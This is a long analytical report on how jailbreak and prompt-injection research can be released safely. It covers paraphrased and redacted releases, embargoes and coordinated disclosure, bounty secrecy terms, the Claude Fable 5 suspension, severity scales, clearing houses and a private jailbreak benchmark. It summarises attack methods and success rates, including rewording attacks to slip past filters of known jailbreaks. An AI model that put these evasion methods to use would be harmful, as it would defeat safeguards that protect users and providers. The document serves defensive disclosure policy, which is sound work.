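Research on defences offers some evidence about rewording, because some defences use a second model to reword each incoming prompt before the main model sees it. If a prompt still succeeds after being reworded, a published paraphrase of it would probably have worked too. Jain and colleagues studied this defence in 2023. *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (2025) describes its aim as breaking up an exact sequence of tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes, while preserving the meaning.

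This approach suits attacks that depend on exact wording, but recent studies have found it much less reliable against others. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) audited six defences on six models, with 13,800 results in all, and found that the assumptions behind the defences largely failed when an attack relied on meaning. One defence, which randomly changes characters in a prompt, increased the attack success rate on the model Phi-4 by 14%. *Blind, Not Weak* (2026) tested a defence that paraphrases each prompt five times and returns an answer consistent with the majority. Attacks still produced 81% of the harmful behaviours in the test, and all of the defence's improvement came from one type of attack.

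*GuardrailAgent* (2026) comes close to the before-and-after test. The researchers sent 1,440 jailbreaks to a model protected by several layers of defence, and 4.9% succeeded. They then reworded each prompt in up to 20 rounds, stopping if the prompt no longer closely resembled the known jailbreaks stored in one of the layers. After rewording, 20 (1.4%) succeeded. The researchers suggest that the changes may have removed features that made the prompts effective.

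The true effect may be smaller than those figures imply. Only 232 of the reworded prompts got past the layer that compares them with known jailbreaks, and 20 of those (8.6%) succeeded. Some of the other 1,208 might have worked on a model without that layer. The researchers were also trying to evade a filter and did not test the prompts on an unprotected model. Someone deciding whether to publish the prompts would need to know how well they work on such a model.

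Prompt injections can still work after a change of language. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026) tested an injection against AI agents that make purchases, and it succeeded in 81.1% of trials across ten languages. The rate was 80.6% in English, 100% in German, Spanish and Japanese, and 44.4% in Russian. Paraphrased versions also worked on most models, but not all. The researchers attribute the injection's success to how models learn to treat claims in the material they read, rather than to any particular wording.

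Rewording can even make a prompt stronger. Bisconti and colleagues had a model restyle 1,200 harmful requests from an MLCommons benchmark while preserving their meaning, then ran both versions once on each of 25 models. The restyled requests succeeded in about 43% of attempts, well above the rate for the originals. The largest increase was 18 times according to the abstract, but three times according to the introduction. The originals were plain requests that models often refuse, so they had more room to improve than a working jailbreak would. Still, a researcher cannot assume a paraphrase is weaker than the original without testing it.

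Published paraphrases could also help attackers get past filters that look for known wording. In *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* (2026), researchers had a model write 300 variants of 60 attack templates to test how well defences hold up against rewording. They told the model to keep each attack's intent but avoid the original's trigger words, so such filters could miss the variants. A provider that relies on these filters needs the original text as well as the paraphrase.

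### The rewriting experiment on b3

Bazinska and colleagues also had a language model rewrite attacks, but they did so to test whether b3 would rank models differently with other simulated agents. They designed ten new agents, gave the attacker different goals, and had GPT-4.1 adapt the existing attacks to them. The adapted attacks were weaker, since nobody had written them for those agents. The researchers then had GPT-4.1 adapt the attacks back to the original agents and ranked the models again.

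They report that the quality of the attacks fell substantially when GPT-4.1 moved them to new settings, but they do not say by how much. The ranking on the new agents correlated with the original ranking at 0.75, and the ranking from the attacks that GPT-4.1 had rewritten twice correlated with it at 0.57. About 3% of random rankings would match the original at least as well as the first of these, and about 10% at least as well as the second.

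Those percentages fit a comparison of seven models, the number in the game, and not the full list that b3 tested. Spearman's correlation is

1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)),

where *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. With seven models, a correlation of 0.57 means that the squared differences add up to 24. That would happen, for example, if the models in first and third place swapped, along with second and fourth, and fifth and seventh. Only the model in sixth place would keep its position. A benchmark whose order can change this much is a poor basis for choosing between models.

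GPT-4.1 had instructions to change the attack's goal and keep its style, tone and structure, whereas a paraphrase keeps the meaning and changes the wording. The results show that automated rewriting can weaken attacks and make a benchmark less reliable, but they don't show how much a faithful paraphrase would weaken attacks. The correlations also measure only how the models rank, and the ranking would stay the same if every attack became half as strong on every model.

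An attacker could use the same process to adapt a published attack to a new target, though the attack would lose some strength. Bazinska and colleagues published only an excerpt of their instructions to GPT-4.1, citing ethical concerns.

### Three documented releases

Paraphrase seems to be almost unused as a release measure. No prominent collection appears to have published paraphrases in place of the originals. The closest case is the harmless poem that Bisconti and colleagues printed, but it shares only the form of their 20 prompts, not the content, so it works more like a description. *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* made its 300 variants public, but as additional test attacks rather than safer substitutes.

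Three recent projects document other ways of altering a release. *Unvalidated Trust* (Schwarz, 2025) catalogued 41 patterns of risk in systems built on language models. *ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) had an attacking model hold 15 conversations with three leading models, and four of the conversations ended in a jailbreak. *DACE* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) trained an attacking model and a defending model against each other and kept an archive of successful attacks.

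| Release | Available to everyone | Withheld from the public |
|---|---|---|
| Schwarz | Sanitised prompts, scoring rules and summary figures | Full transcripts and high-risk details of the prompts |
| Owiredu-Ashley | Code, conversation logs, scores and the general types of attack | Exact attack prompts and two of the five harmful objectives |
| Yu and colleagues | Defending model, code and an archive without operational details | Attacking model and the full archive |

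None of the three appears to have measured how well attacks work when someone has only the public version.

Schwarz replaced details in the model's answers, such as file paths, system commands and the location of passwords, with placeholders, but left the order of the steps intact to show how the problem arose. This makes the published answers less dangerous, but the prompts that produced them may still work. Affected providers and peer reviewers can get the full transcripts, while other readers have to rely on the redacted version. Schwarz also offers providers and reviewers a cryptographic commitment, a kind of digital fingerprint that lets them confirm that everyone received the same unaltered files.

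Owiredu-Ashley withheld the exact prompts, arguing that they could help attackers without adding much for researchers, but named the general types of attack because earlier papers had already described them. Withholding the prompts probably offers little protection. Three of the four jailbreaks succeeded on the first message, so those attacks did not need a long, carefully adapted conversation. The paper also lists the attacking model among the tools it releases, and anyone who runs that model can generate new prompts. Other researchers also lose a way to check a very small study. Each model faced each harmful objective in only one conversation, so a success could have been luck. Researchers can ask Owiredu-Ashley for the full material to replicate the study.

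Yu and colleagues kept their attacking model private, which closes that gap. Their public archive preserves the structure of the attacks but leaves out operational details, and anyone who wants the full archive must agree not to misuse it. But the structure may be the most valuable part. Yu and colleagues compared their attacking model with the same model before training, using Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 as targets. When each attacker wrote one prompt per request, training improved the success rate by only about 1.9 percentage points. When the attackers were used inside programs that search for a working prompt over many attempts, the improvement was between 4 and 11 points. They conclude that the model had learned a wide range of strategies rather than one effective phrasing. If the same is true of the archived attacks, someone who has their structure can supply the missing details. However,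 the experiment tested only the attacking model, so the archive would need a separate test.

Such a test would not have required much extra work. Schwarz had already run most experiments 50 or 100 times on each model, and Yu and colleagues already had automated judges. Both could have tested the public versions the same way, after filling any placeholders with standard details from a benchmark. An attacker would fill them too, so a test that left them in would understate the risk.

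## Delaying publication until providers can respond

Rewording or redacting a prompt makes it less useful to researchers as well as to attackers. Delaying publication leaves the text intact and gives the provider time to stop the prompt from working. How much the delay helps depends mainly on how quickly the provider can act and how soon somebody else would have found the same prompt.

### Embargo, escrow and indefinite withholding

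An embargo lasts for an agreed period, such as 90 days, after which the researcher can publish even if a provider objects. In an escrow, a third party holds the prompts until a set date or event, such as a confirmed fix, and neither the researcher nor the provider alone can change the date. If nobody has promised to publish, the researcher is withholding the prompts indefinitely, whether or not the provider knows about them.

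A provider that knows the release date has a reason to finish its fix before then. If it knows the prompts will never be published, it has less reason to hurry, and outsiders never learn how long the fix took. But with a fixed date, researchers may publish a prompt that still works. Withholding the prompts until the provider has a fix avoids this, though the delay may never end. Researchers can compromise by agreeing to publish after the fix or after 180 days, whichever comes first.

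Escrow of adversarial prompts seems to exist mainly in proposals for a clearing house. A researcher who fears losing credit during a long wait can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the prompt file on the first day. Attackers can't use the fingerprint, but the researcher can later use it to prove they had the prompts by that date.

### Coordinated disclosure in software

The practice comes from coordinated vulnerability disclosure in software security. As Lent and colleagues describe it, the finder makes a reasonable effort to report a flaw to the vendor before publishing, often on an agreed timeline. The public announcement includes advice on fixing the flaw or limiting the damage. An international standard, ISO 29147, covers the process.

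In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) present the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) as the model to follow. CERT/CC, part of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, has taken reports of software flaws since 1988. It works on fixes with every affected vendor, helps to arrange embargoes and publishes advisories once the fixes are out, and no single vendor can suppress a finding. Barton-Cooper and Gleave call the arrangement a compromise that researchers and vendors reached after a long struggle.

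AI developers took an interest in the idea early. Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* proposed that developers tell each other about serious risks and the measures that reduce them, and cited software disclosure as the precedent. Academic researchers have been slower. None of the 80 papers that Lent and colleagues read stated that its authors had notified a company before publishing. Many of those authors had attacked old models or ones they had trained themselves, which partly explains the result, but the papers on current commercial models didn't mention notifying a company either.

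Lent and colleagues also point out that disclosure does not scale. Their field expects researchers to test more and more models and languages, but each notice ideally involves a personal exchange with the affected organisation. Reporting one jailbreak for one model takes a single email, but a researcher who has tested thousands of prompts on 30 models has to sort the results by provider and then follow up on a dozen or more conversations.

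### From notice to release

A useful notice lets the provider reproduce the problem. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025), Longpre and Appel present a standard form for reporting the system tested, the times of the tests, the steps to reproduce the flaw and the policy it breaks. They also recommend stating how often the bad output appears, so that the provider can tell whether a jailbreak works reliably or succeeded by chance.

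Lent and colleagues suggest contacting small developers by email or by opening an issue on the site that hosts the model, such as GitHub or Hugging Face. These issues are usually public, so pasting the prompts into one publishes them. It is safer to use the issue only to ask for a private contact.

The parties then need to agree when the embargo starts. Suppose a researcher finds a jailbreak on 1 March and reports it on 10 March, and the provider reproduces it on 15 April. A 90-day embargo would end on 30 May if counted from the discovery, 8 June if counted from the report and 14 July if counted from the reproduction. Counting from the report seems fairest, because the provider gets the full period but cannot lengthen it by failing to answer. A provider may well fail to answer. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed a universal jailbreak, one that works across a wide range of harmful requests,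 to the address that SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) gives for such problems. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report receiving only an automated reply.

The provider can respond by retraining the model, adding a filter or watching for accounts that use the technique. Someone, preferably from outside the company, then has to check that the response worked. They can run the same before-and-after test as for a reworded prompt, but should add close variants of each prompt. Otherwise, a filter that recognises only the reported text would pass.

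The researcher can publish only the prompts that have stopped working, which amounts to applying a success threshold after the fix instead of before it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a stricter approach for official testing programmes, in which secrecy agreements would let researchers describe their work at a high level once the fix is in place or the embargo period is over, but could still cover the full prompts and the harmful outputs.

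A delay also makes contamination more likely, since the notified providers have had months to train on the prompts. A researcher who wants to compare providers needs a second set that none of them has seen.

### How long researchers wait

Lent and colleagues advise researchers to contact the affected parties 60 to 90 days before publication and to say so in the paper. In *PrompTrend*, Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues (2025) collected 198 adversarial prompts from online communities, tested them on nine commercial models and gave each a risk score from 0 to 100. Their policy for prompts scoring 80 or more was to tell the vendor within 48 hours of discovery and wait 90 days before publishing.

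Anthropic's policies differ depending on whether it is reporting a flaw or receiving a report. When it finds flaws in other organisations' software, it aims to share the details after 30 or 45 days, depending on severity, or after a patch. When outsiders find flaws in Anthropic's systems, it asks them not to tell anyone else until it gives written permission, and it sets no deadline for giving it.

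| Policy | What it covers | Wait before publication |
|---|---|---|
| Lent and colleagues | Research on attacks against language models | 60 to 90 days after notice |
| Gasmi and colleagues | Prompts scoring 80 or more | 90 days, with notice within 48 hours |
| Anthropic, as finder | Critical and high-severity software flaws | 30 days, or after a patch |
| Anthropic, as finder | All other software flaws | 45 days, or after a patch |
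| Anthropic, as recipient | Flaws in its own infrastructure and code | Until it confirms in writing |

The PrompTrend rule never applied, because no prompt in the collection scored above 47. Prompts in the moderate band, from 34 to 66, still succeeded in 16.9% of the tests that Gasmi and colleagues used to check their scores, but the rule did not require the researchers to tell anyone about those prompts.

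The scoring formula also makes the rule unlikely to apply when an embargo would be most useful. In this study, the score was the sum of three ratings out of 100, each multiplied by 0.33: the harm a prompt could do, its technical sophistication and how widely people had adopted it. A new jailbreak that nobody else has seen gets zero for adoption, so it can score at most 66. Gasmi and colleagues also describe a fuller formula with six ratings, in which adoption and speed of spread have a combined weight of 0.30, so an unshared jailbreak cannot score above 70 before adjustments. A prompt would normally have to be popular already to reach 80, and by then an embargo would conceal very little. A rule meant to trigger embargoes should leave popularity out of the score.

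Examples of research that was held back until a provider responded and then published are hard to find. Lent and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Carlini and others, who told OpenAI about a way to steal part of a commercial model and published after the company had responded and reduced the risk. That paper described a method of attack rather than a collection of prompts. No prominent collection of jailbreaks or prompt injections appears to have been held under an embargo and released when it ended.

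### The chance that somebody else finds it first

A delay protects people only while nobody else has the prompt. Suppose outsiders have a fixed chance *q* of finding the same flaw on any given day, and the provider needs *T* days to fix it. The chance that somebody finds it before the fix is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*T*.

With a 1% daily chance and a fix that takes 60 days, that comes to 1 − 0.99^60, or about 45%. The table shows the result for other illustrative values.

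| Days to fix | 0.1% chance a day | 1% chance a day | 5% chance a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1% | 7% | 30% |
| 30 | 3% | 26% | 79% |
| 60 | 6% | 45% | 95% |
| 90 | 9% | 60% | 99% |

Delaying publication is useful even with a 45% chance of rediscovery, because the outsider might not find the flaw until day 50. Attackers have the prompt for all 60 days before the fix if the researcher publishes at once, but for only about 15 days on average if the researcher waits. The real benefit is probably larger, since the person who rediscovers the flaw may be harmless or may keep it private, whereas publication gives it to everyone.

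The result is much worse if no fix comes. Over a year, immediate publication exposes the model for 365 days, and a 90-day embargo reduces that to about 306, nearly all of them after publication. Delay can still be worthwhile if the provider retires the model before the embargo ends, but nobody can retire the downloaded copies of an open-weight model.

The daily chance of rediscovery will vary in practice. It probably rises when a model launches and many people start testing it. It may also rise when a researcher announces that a jailbreak exists, even without giving details, because others then know to look for it. If an announcement raised the daily chance from 1% to 2%, the chance of rediscovery within 60 days would rise from 45% to 70%. Researchers who want the full benefit of an embargo should therefore keep both the finding and the prompt secret.

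The model also assumes that attackers need this particular flaw. A system might instead have 100 equally obscure jailbreaks, each with a 0.1% chance of discovery a day. A 60-day embargo on one would be very likely to hold, since the chance of rediscovery in that time is only 6%. But the chance that attackers would find at least one of the 100 is over 99%, so keeping one secret and fixing it would hardly reduce their chance of finding a jailbreak that works.

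Some evidence suggests that current models have many such flaws. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention research by one of the two that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two out of four leading models. 0DIN, a company that pays people for reports of AI flaws, said it already had 11 working jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, when a different jailbreak made headlines in June 2026. That is the company's own count, and the 11 would not all be equally useful to an attacker. Where flaws are this common, the main value of reporting one is that the provider may be able to block others like it.

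### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the company's timeline of a widely reported jailbreak that led the US government to intervene three days after the model's release. On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted partners. Both run on the same underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards. Researchers at Amazon found a way past those safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. The government learned of their report and on 12 June ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

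Accounts differ on how serious the jailbreak was and whether Anthropic had a fair chance to respond. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a commentary from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, attributes the order to Anthropic's failure to fix the jailbreak immediately and disable access. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that the government's letter gave no details and that officials had supplied only verbal evidence. The company had reviewed a report that it believed had led to the order, and considered the findings minor. It later said that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same exploit code.

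Anthropic then trained a new classifier, a smaller model that screens requests and answers, to recognise the reported technique. The company says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and that the answers in the remaining cases are not detailed enough to help an attacker. CAISI, the government's AI testing body, checked the safeguards before and after the change. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

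The order lasted 18 days, far less than a 60- or 90-day embargo. At a 1% daily chance of rediscovery, a fix that took 18 days would leave a 17% chance that somebody else found the jailbreak before it was fixed. But Anthropic had an exceptional reason to hurry because its newest models were offline, and government staff helped test the solution. An unpaid researcher who emails a jailbreak to a company cannot expect the same speed.

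The episode also shows that an embargo can fail even if nothing is published. A finding can reach a government before the provider has enough detail to reproduce it, and officials may then act on their own timetable. Giving the provider and the relevant agency the same evidence on the same day could reduce this risk.

### Whether a jailbreak can be fixed in time

Google has argued that programmes for disclosing jailbreaks are the wrong solution, because fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who report this view, disagree, arguing that some methods let a defender block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples.

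Much of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "fix". A provider can stop a known technique from working, or it can remove the weakness that makes jailbreaks possible. The new classifier for Fable 5 shows that stopping a known technique can take less than three weeks. Retraining in the experiment by Diao and colleagues also stopped nearly all attacks like those in the training data, but it helped much less against other attacks.

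Nobody knows how to make a model immune to adversarial prompts. Lent and colleagues write that a flaw in a model may be inherent or may be prohibitively expensive to fix by retraining, whereas a software flaw often needs only a few changed lines of code. More generally, according to CNAS, a model learns from examples which requests to answer and which to refuse, and no set of examples draws that line correctly in every case. Anthropic suspects that no provider can currently make a model that resists every jailbreak.

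Google's objection is weaker than it sounds, because an embargo only has to give the provider time to block the prompts in a particular report. The provider can do that in 90 days, even though the general weakness may take years to solve. The objection is stronger if the published prompts teach readers a technique whose variants still work. Researchers should therefore test variants before release and keep withholding the prompts if the variants succeed.

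Blocking a technique can also affect harmless requests. Anthropic says its new classifier flags more of them during ordinary coding work. Widening the filters after every report would gradually make the model less useful, so a provider may reasonably decide to leave a minor jailbreak alone. In that case, the prompt still works when the embargo ends, and the provider does not intend to fix it.

Software researchers usually publish a flaw even if the vendor hasn't fixed it, partly because users can protect themselves by switching off the faulty product. This reasoning applies fairly well to prompt injections, since a company that learns its email assistant is vulnerable can stop it from sending messages. It is much weaker for jailbreaks, because the people at risk, such as the target of a cyberattack that a jailbroken model helped to plan, often don't use the product and gain nothing from reading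 the prompt. A researcher can warn the public that an unfixed jailbreak exists without publishing the prompt.

Injections are also harder to fix because the model's provider and the makers of each product may all have to act. An embargo that lasts until all of them have acted could take years, while one with a fixed end date will leave some products exposed. Open-weight models raise the same problem. A delay could give companies that run such a model time to add a filter or switch models, but no complete list of those companies exists, and telling all of them would be close to telling the public.

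### Reporting channels and their secrecy terms

According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with a concrete way to report jailbreaks. Both authors have a stake in the subject. Barton-Cooper has found and reported jailbreaks independently, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers. They write that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from any disclosure programmes they have. Google's users can mark an answer as unsafe, but they cannot describe the technique behind it or find out whether anyone acted.

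Anthropic's reporting routes vary widely in what they let a researcher publish. The strictest is the *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, which offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that extracts information about biological threats. Anthropic grades each jailbreak against an internal rubric. Participants must apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement. They may not reveal any jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", outside the programme without Anthropic's consent, and the terms set no end date for this restriction. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that OpenAI's programme also places all prompts and findings under a non-disclosure agreement.

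They add that anyone who is not accepted, or who refuses to sign, has nowhere to report such a jailbreak safely. That seems overstated in Anthropic's case. As of January 2026, its *Public Vulnerability Reporting* page had a form on which anyone could submit universal jailbreaks related to biological threats. Anthropic's general security programme excludes jailbreaks, but the May 2026 version of its rules gave an email address for reporting them. Anthropic does not specify, for either route, how long the sender should wait before publishing if nobody replies.

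The most open reporting route came out of the Fable 5 episode. When Anthropic announced the model's return, it also launched a programme for reporting cyber jailbreaks through HackerOne, which handles such reports for many companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe the programme's terms as unusually transparent. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing a non-disclosure agreement, publish it after coordinating the date with Anthropic, and report it to other affected companies. The programme pays nothing and covers only Fable 5.

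Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic treats cyber and biological jailbreaks differently because it came under more outside pressure over cyber jailbreaks. Another, better reason may be that a model's old answer about how to exploit a software flaw loses most of its value once the vendor has patched the flaw, while instructions for a biological weapon stay dangerous after the jailbreak that produced them stops working. That would justify permanent secrecy for the harmful answers and for the test questions, which Anthropic reuses. It is harder to see why a participant should need permission to say that a jailbreak existed and that Anthropic took two months to fix it.

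Open-ended secrecy also causes trouble when a jailbreak works on several companies' models, because a participant who reports it to one company cannot be sure of being free to warn the others. Anthropic's general *Responsible Disclosure Policy* avoids this problem. It allows researchers to report similar flaws to other organisations and commits the company to never trying to restrict this.

Strict terms may also push people out of the official programmes. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that many jailbreakers post their findings on X, and that some readers of the technology forum Hacker News objected to the secrecy terms of an OpenAI bounty for biological jailbreaks. Katie Moussouris, who set up Microsoft's first bounty programme, has questioned why anyone would sign such an agreement just to tell an organisation what is wrong with it. If the people who refuse to sign publish without warning,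 the provider gets less notice than it would have had under a 90-day embargo.

### A shared scale for severity

Providers cannot treat every report as an emergency, so they need a way to rank them. Working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, Anthropic has drafted a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale that runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The assessor gives a jailbreak points on four criteria and adds them up:

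- how far it takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have
- how many different attacks it helps with
- how little effort it takes to turn into a working attack
- how easily an attacker could obtain it.

On the last criterion, a public jailbreak gets the maximum score, while one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets zero. Publishing a prompt can therefore raise its severity level even if the prompt and the model stay the same. This makes sense as a measure of danger, but it could reward early publication, because a researcher who waits may get a lower level and a slower response than one who posts the prompt online. Assessors can raise the final level at their discretion, for example when no fix is likely soon, but cannot lower it below the total from the four criteria.

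Under the first criterion, if the jailbreak gives attackers nothing beyond their existing tools, the assessor records CJS-0 and stops there. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find it at that time would have been serious. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak would rate CJS-0. This suggests that an embargo could end without a fix once other tools can do whatever the jailbreak unlocks.

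The rule also favors Anthropic's position in the Fable 5 dispute. Anthropic says other models could do everything described in the Amazon report, which would put that jailbreak at or near the bottom of the scale. Officials evidently judged it differently. An outside assessor would make the ratings more credible, as would published examples from several companies.

CNAS proposes a similar scale for government use. Its measure of how far a jailbreak has spread distinguishes a published technique from a published prompt. The draft from Anthropic and its partners has no separate steps for the two, although a prompt that readers can copy is usually more dangerous than a description they have to work from.

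### Proposals for a clearing house

Several groups want an independent body to manage the process. In Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025), the MIT researcher Shayne Longpre says people who find a flaw can currently either email the developer and hear nothing more, or shame the company on social media. Longpre and Appel propose a Disclosure Coordination Center that would pass each report to everyone who might need to act, including model developers, hosting sites, app makers and government agencies. For sensitive flaws, the center would set the length of the embargo and handle requests for more time. This would be much like escrow, since a third party would control when the public learned of the flaw.

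Barton-Cooper and Gleave have a similar plan for jailbreaks. Their clearing house would grade each submission on a common scale, tell all affected companies and relevant government bodies at the same time, and give them a limited time to respond. It would then help the finder publish, pay a bounty from a fund that the companies support, and report how long each model's provider took to fix its flaws. These repair times would be especially useful because the argument over how quickly companies can fix jailbreaks currently rests on a few examples.

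Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that in July 2026 researchers from MIT, Stanford and four other US universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports of AI flaws into CERT/CC's existing process. This may be a first version of a disclosure system for AI flaws, but the project is at an early stage and developers do not have to take part.

CNAS would have two US government agencies, CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA), receive reports, reproduce each attack, test it on models from across the industry and authorise public disclosure. The agencies have the technical staff and could get companies to respond. But the NSA also gathers foreign intelligence, so it might sometimes want a jailbreak of another country's model to stay unfixed. Researchers outside the United States might also hesitate to send working attacks to an American intelligence agency. An independent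 body with a public deadline would avoid both problems, though it would have less power over a company that ignored it.

Any clearing house would also be a target for theft because it would hold many working jailbreaks, and it would have to send copies to many recipients. If 20 organisations receive a prompt and each has a 2% chance of leaking it during the embargo, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33%. Telling only five would cut the chance to about 10%, but would leave the other 15 unprepared when the prompt is published. The clearing house could reduce the risk by sending full prompts only to companies whose models have failed its tests, and a short warning to everyone else.

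## Keeping prompts private and granting access on request

An embargo normally ends with publication. Some researchers instead keep their prompts private for as long as the prompts are useful, and decide who may see them. In a private test, the organisation that holds the prompts runs them on the models and publishes only the results. With gated access, other people must apply to get the file.

### What outsiders can check

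Anyone can read and run the prompts in a filtered public file such as b3's, but nobody outside the project can check the prompts that the authors removed. With gated access, approved applicants can check everything, including by relabeling the responses, looking for mistakes and running the prompts on a new model. Everyone else has to rely on what those applicants report.

Outsiders can check much less when a test is private. They can judge whether the method is sensible and whether the published numbers are consistent, but not whether the prompts were fair or the judge's verdicts were right, unless the organisation gives someone access. Outside testers such as METR and Apollo Research had begun to evaluate Anthropic's and OpenAI's models before launch, but Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) complained in *HELM Safety* that the wider research community could not corroborate the results.

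### The MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark

MLCommons released a private jailbreak test in October 2026 and explained its secrecy in unusual detail. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, built the test from AILuminate, an older MLCommons safety test made up mostly of requests with no jailbreak applied. They ran about 12,000 public AILuminate prompts on 12 models and kept those that had drawn an unsafe response from at least two. They then ranked the remaining prompts by how many models had responded safely, and two reviewers picked 24 from the top 75 for each of 11 kinds of harm. Most models handle the resulting 264 "seed" prompts safely but some do not, which leaves room for a jailbreak to increase the number of unsafe responses.

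The researchers tested eight open-weight models, chosen mainly by number of downloads, on the seeds in plain form and as jailbreaks made with twelve known attacks. The same automated judge graded both sets of responses. The results exclude one attack because the judge could not grade it properly. Across the other eleven, the share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% with the plain seeds to 18.65% with the jailbreaks. MLCommons calls this difference, here 7.57 percentage points, the Resilience Gap.

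The gap varied widely between models. It averaged about 21 points for the three models with up to 31 billion parameters, but three of the five larger models gave fewer unsafe responses to the jailbreaks than to the plain requests. Those models may have recognised the jailbreaks or failed to understand the rewritten requests, or the judge may have missed harmful content in disguised answers. Maple and colleagues can't yet tell which explanation is right. If the prompts and responses were public, other researchers could read them and try to find out.

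Outsiders can still compare the published numbers, and some are inconsistent. On a sample of 859 responses that people had labelled, the judge missed 16.4% of the unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. A judge with those error rates would flag about 38% of responses as unsafe even for a model that never gave an unsafe one, and more for any other model. The reported rates are only 11% and 19%, so the judge must have wrongly flagged a much smaller share of safe responses in the benchmark than in the sample, perhaps because the sample had more responses that were hard to grade. That explanation would be harmless, but the published error rates still do not describe the benchmark run, and outsiders cannot work out the right ones. Maple and colleagues caution against treating the unsafe-response rates as precise.

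### What MLCommons published and withheld

| Material | Published | Withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Results | Each model's overall grade and Resilience Gap; averages over all models for each kind of harm and each category of attack | Each model's results for a particular kind of harm or category of attack |
| Attacks | The categories and the method of selection | The specific attacks, which seeds each one was used on, the rewritten prompts, the code and the settings |
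| Judge | Its stages, scoring rules and measured error rates | The models and instructions it uses, its thresholds and how it combines verdicts |

Under controlled conditions, authorised auditors and trusted researchers may see the complete evidence, including every prompt and response, the human labels and the scoring records. A member organisation has used this access to review how MLCommons implemented the attacks.

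MLCommons wants to prevent misuse and protect the test. It gave the same two reasons for hiding the attacks in version 0.5, a draft from October 2025 that also left out the names of the tested models. Protecting the test seems the stronger reason. All twelve attacks came from published papers, practitioners' reports or community submissions, and the seeds came from a public file, so an attacker could find most of the material elsewhere. The Jailbreak Foundry experiment showed that AI agents can often rebuild a published attack in under half an hour. Secrecy does still keep the most successful settings from attackers. Maple and colleagues found them by trying each attack in several configurations on three models, and publishing them would save an attacker that work.

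The judge is secret only to protect the test. If developers knew which models and instructions the judge used, they could train their own models to produce answers it would pass, whether or not those answers were safe.

### Judging each release by its worst realistic harm

Nobody can recall a published result, so Maple and colleagues treated every decision to publish as irreversible. They judged each piece of material by the worst harm that could realistically follow from its release, and not by the harm they would typically expect. For each kind of harmful content, they considered

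- how severe the harm would be, how far it could spread and whether anyone could reverse it
- whether the content has any lawful purpose
- whether attackers are held back mainly by a lack of information or by a lack of materials
- how sophisticated the people likely to act on it are.

This standard makes the biggest difference for rare disasters. If a result would almost always be harmless but had a small chance of helping somebody kill thousands of people, its typical harm would be close to zero and its worst harm enormous. But imaginative reviewers could use the standard to justify withholding nearly anything, so a lot depends on which harms they accept as realistic. It also leaves out the benefits of publishing, which somebody has to weigh separately.

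Indiscriminate weapons and child sexual exploitation received the closest scrutiny, with different outcomes. The worst harms from such weapons are catastrophic and hard to contain, and a lack of specialised knowledge is a large part of what stops people from causing them. For weapons, MLCommons has published only the average over all eight models, which rose from 3.65% to 17.85% under attack, and it expects never to publish anything more detailed. An attacker could use a ranking of open-weight models by how readily they help with weapons to choose which one to download.

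In a later version, MLCommons expects to publish each model's results for content that sexually exploits children, even though such content has no lawful purpose and the results could point offenders to the weakest model. Child-safety experts told MLCommons that the results would help organisations that respond to such abuse, and this benefit outweighed the risk.

Unlike MLCommons, Gray Swan publishes weapons results for each model in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, though it keeps the prompts private. In November 2026, jailbreaks seeking help with chemical weapons succeeded in 1.4% of attempts on GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% on Gemini 4 Neon. For biological weapons, the figures were 2.9% and 6.2%. Both are closed models, which their providers can patch after a poor result, while MLCommons' eight are open-weight. That difference would justify stricter secrecy for open-weight models, but MLCommons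 has not limited its rule to them. Publishing only an average also protects a provider with weak safeguards from pressure to improve them.

### Why results for each model have to wait

A member organisation suggested that results this sensitive carry a duty of accuracy. MLCommons agreed, and will publish a model's result for a particular kind of harm only with a margin of error. Version 1.0 cannot provide these margins, so MLCommons withheld all 88 results, one for each of eight models on each of 11 kinds of harm.

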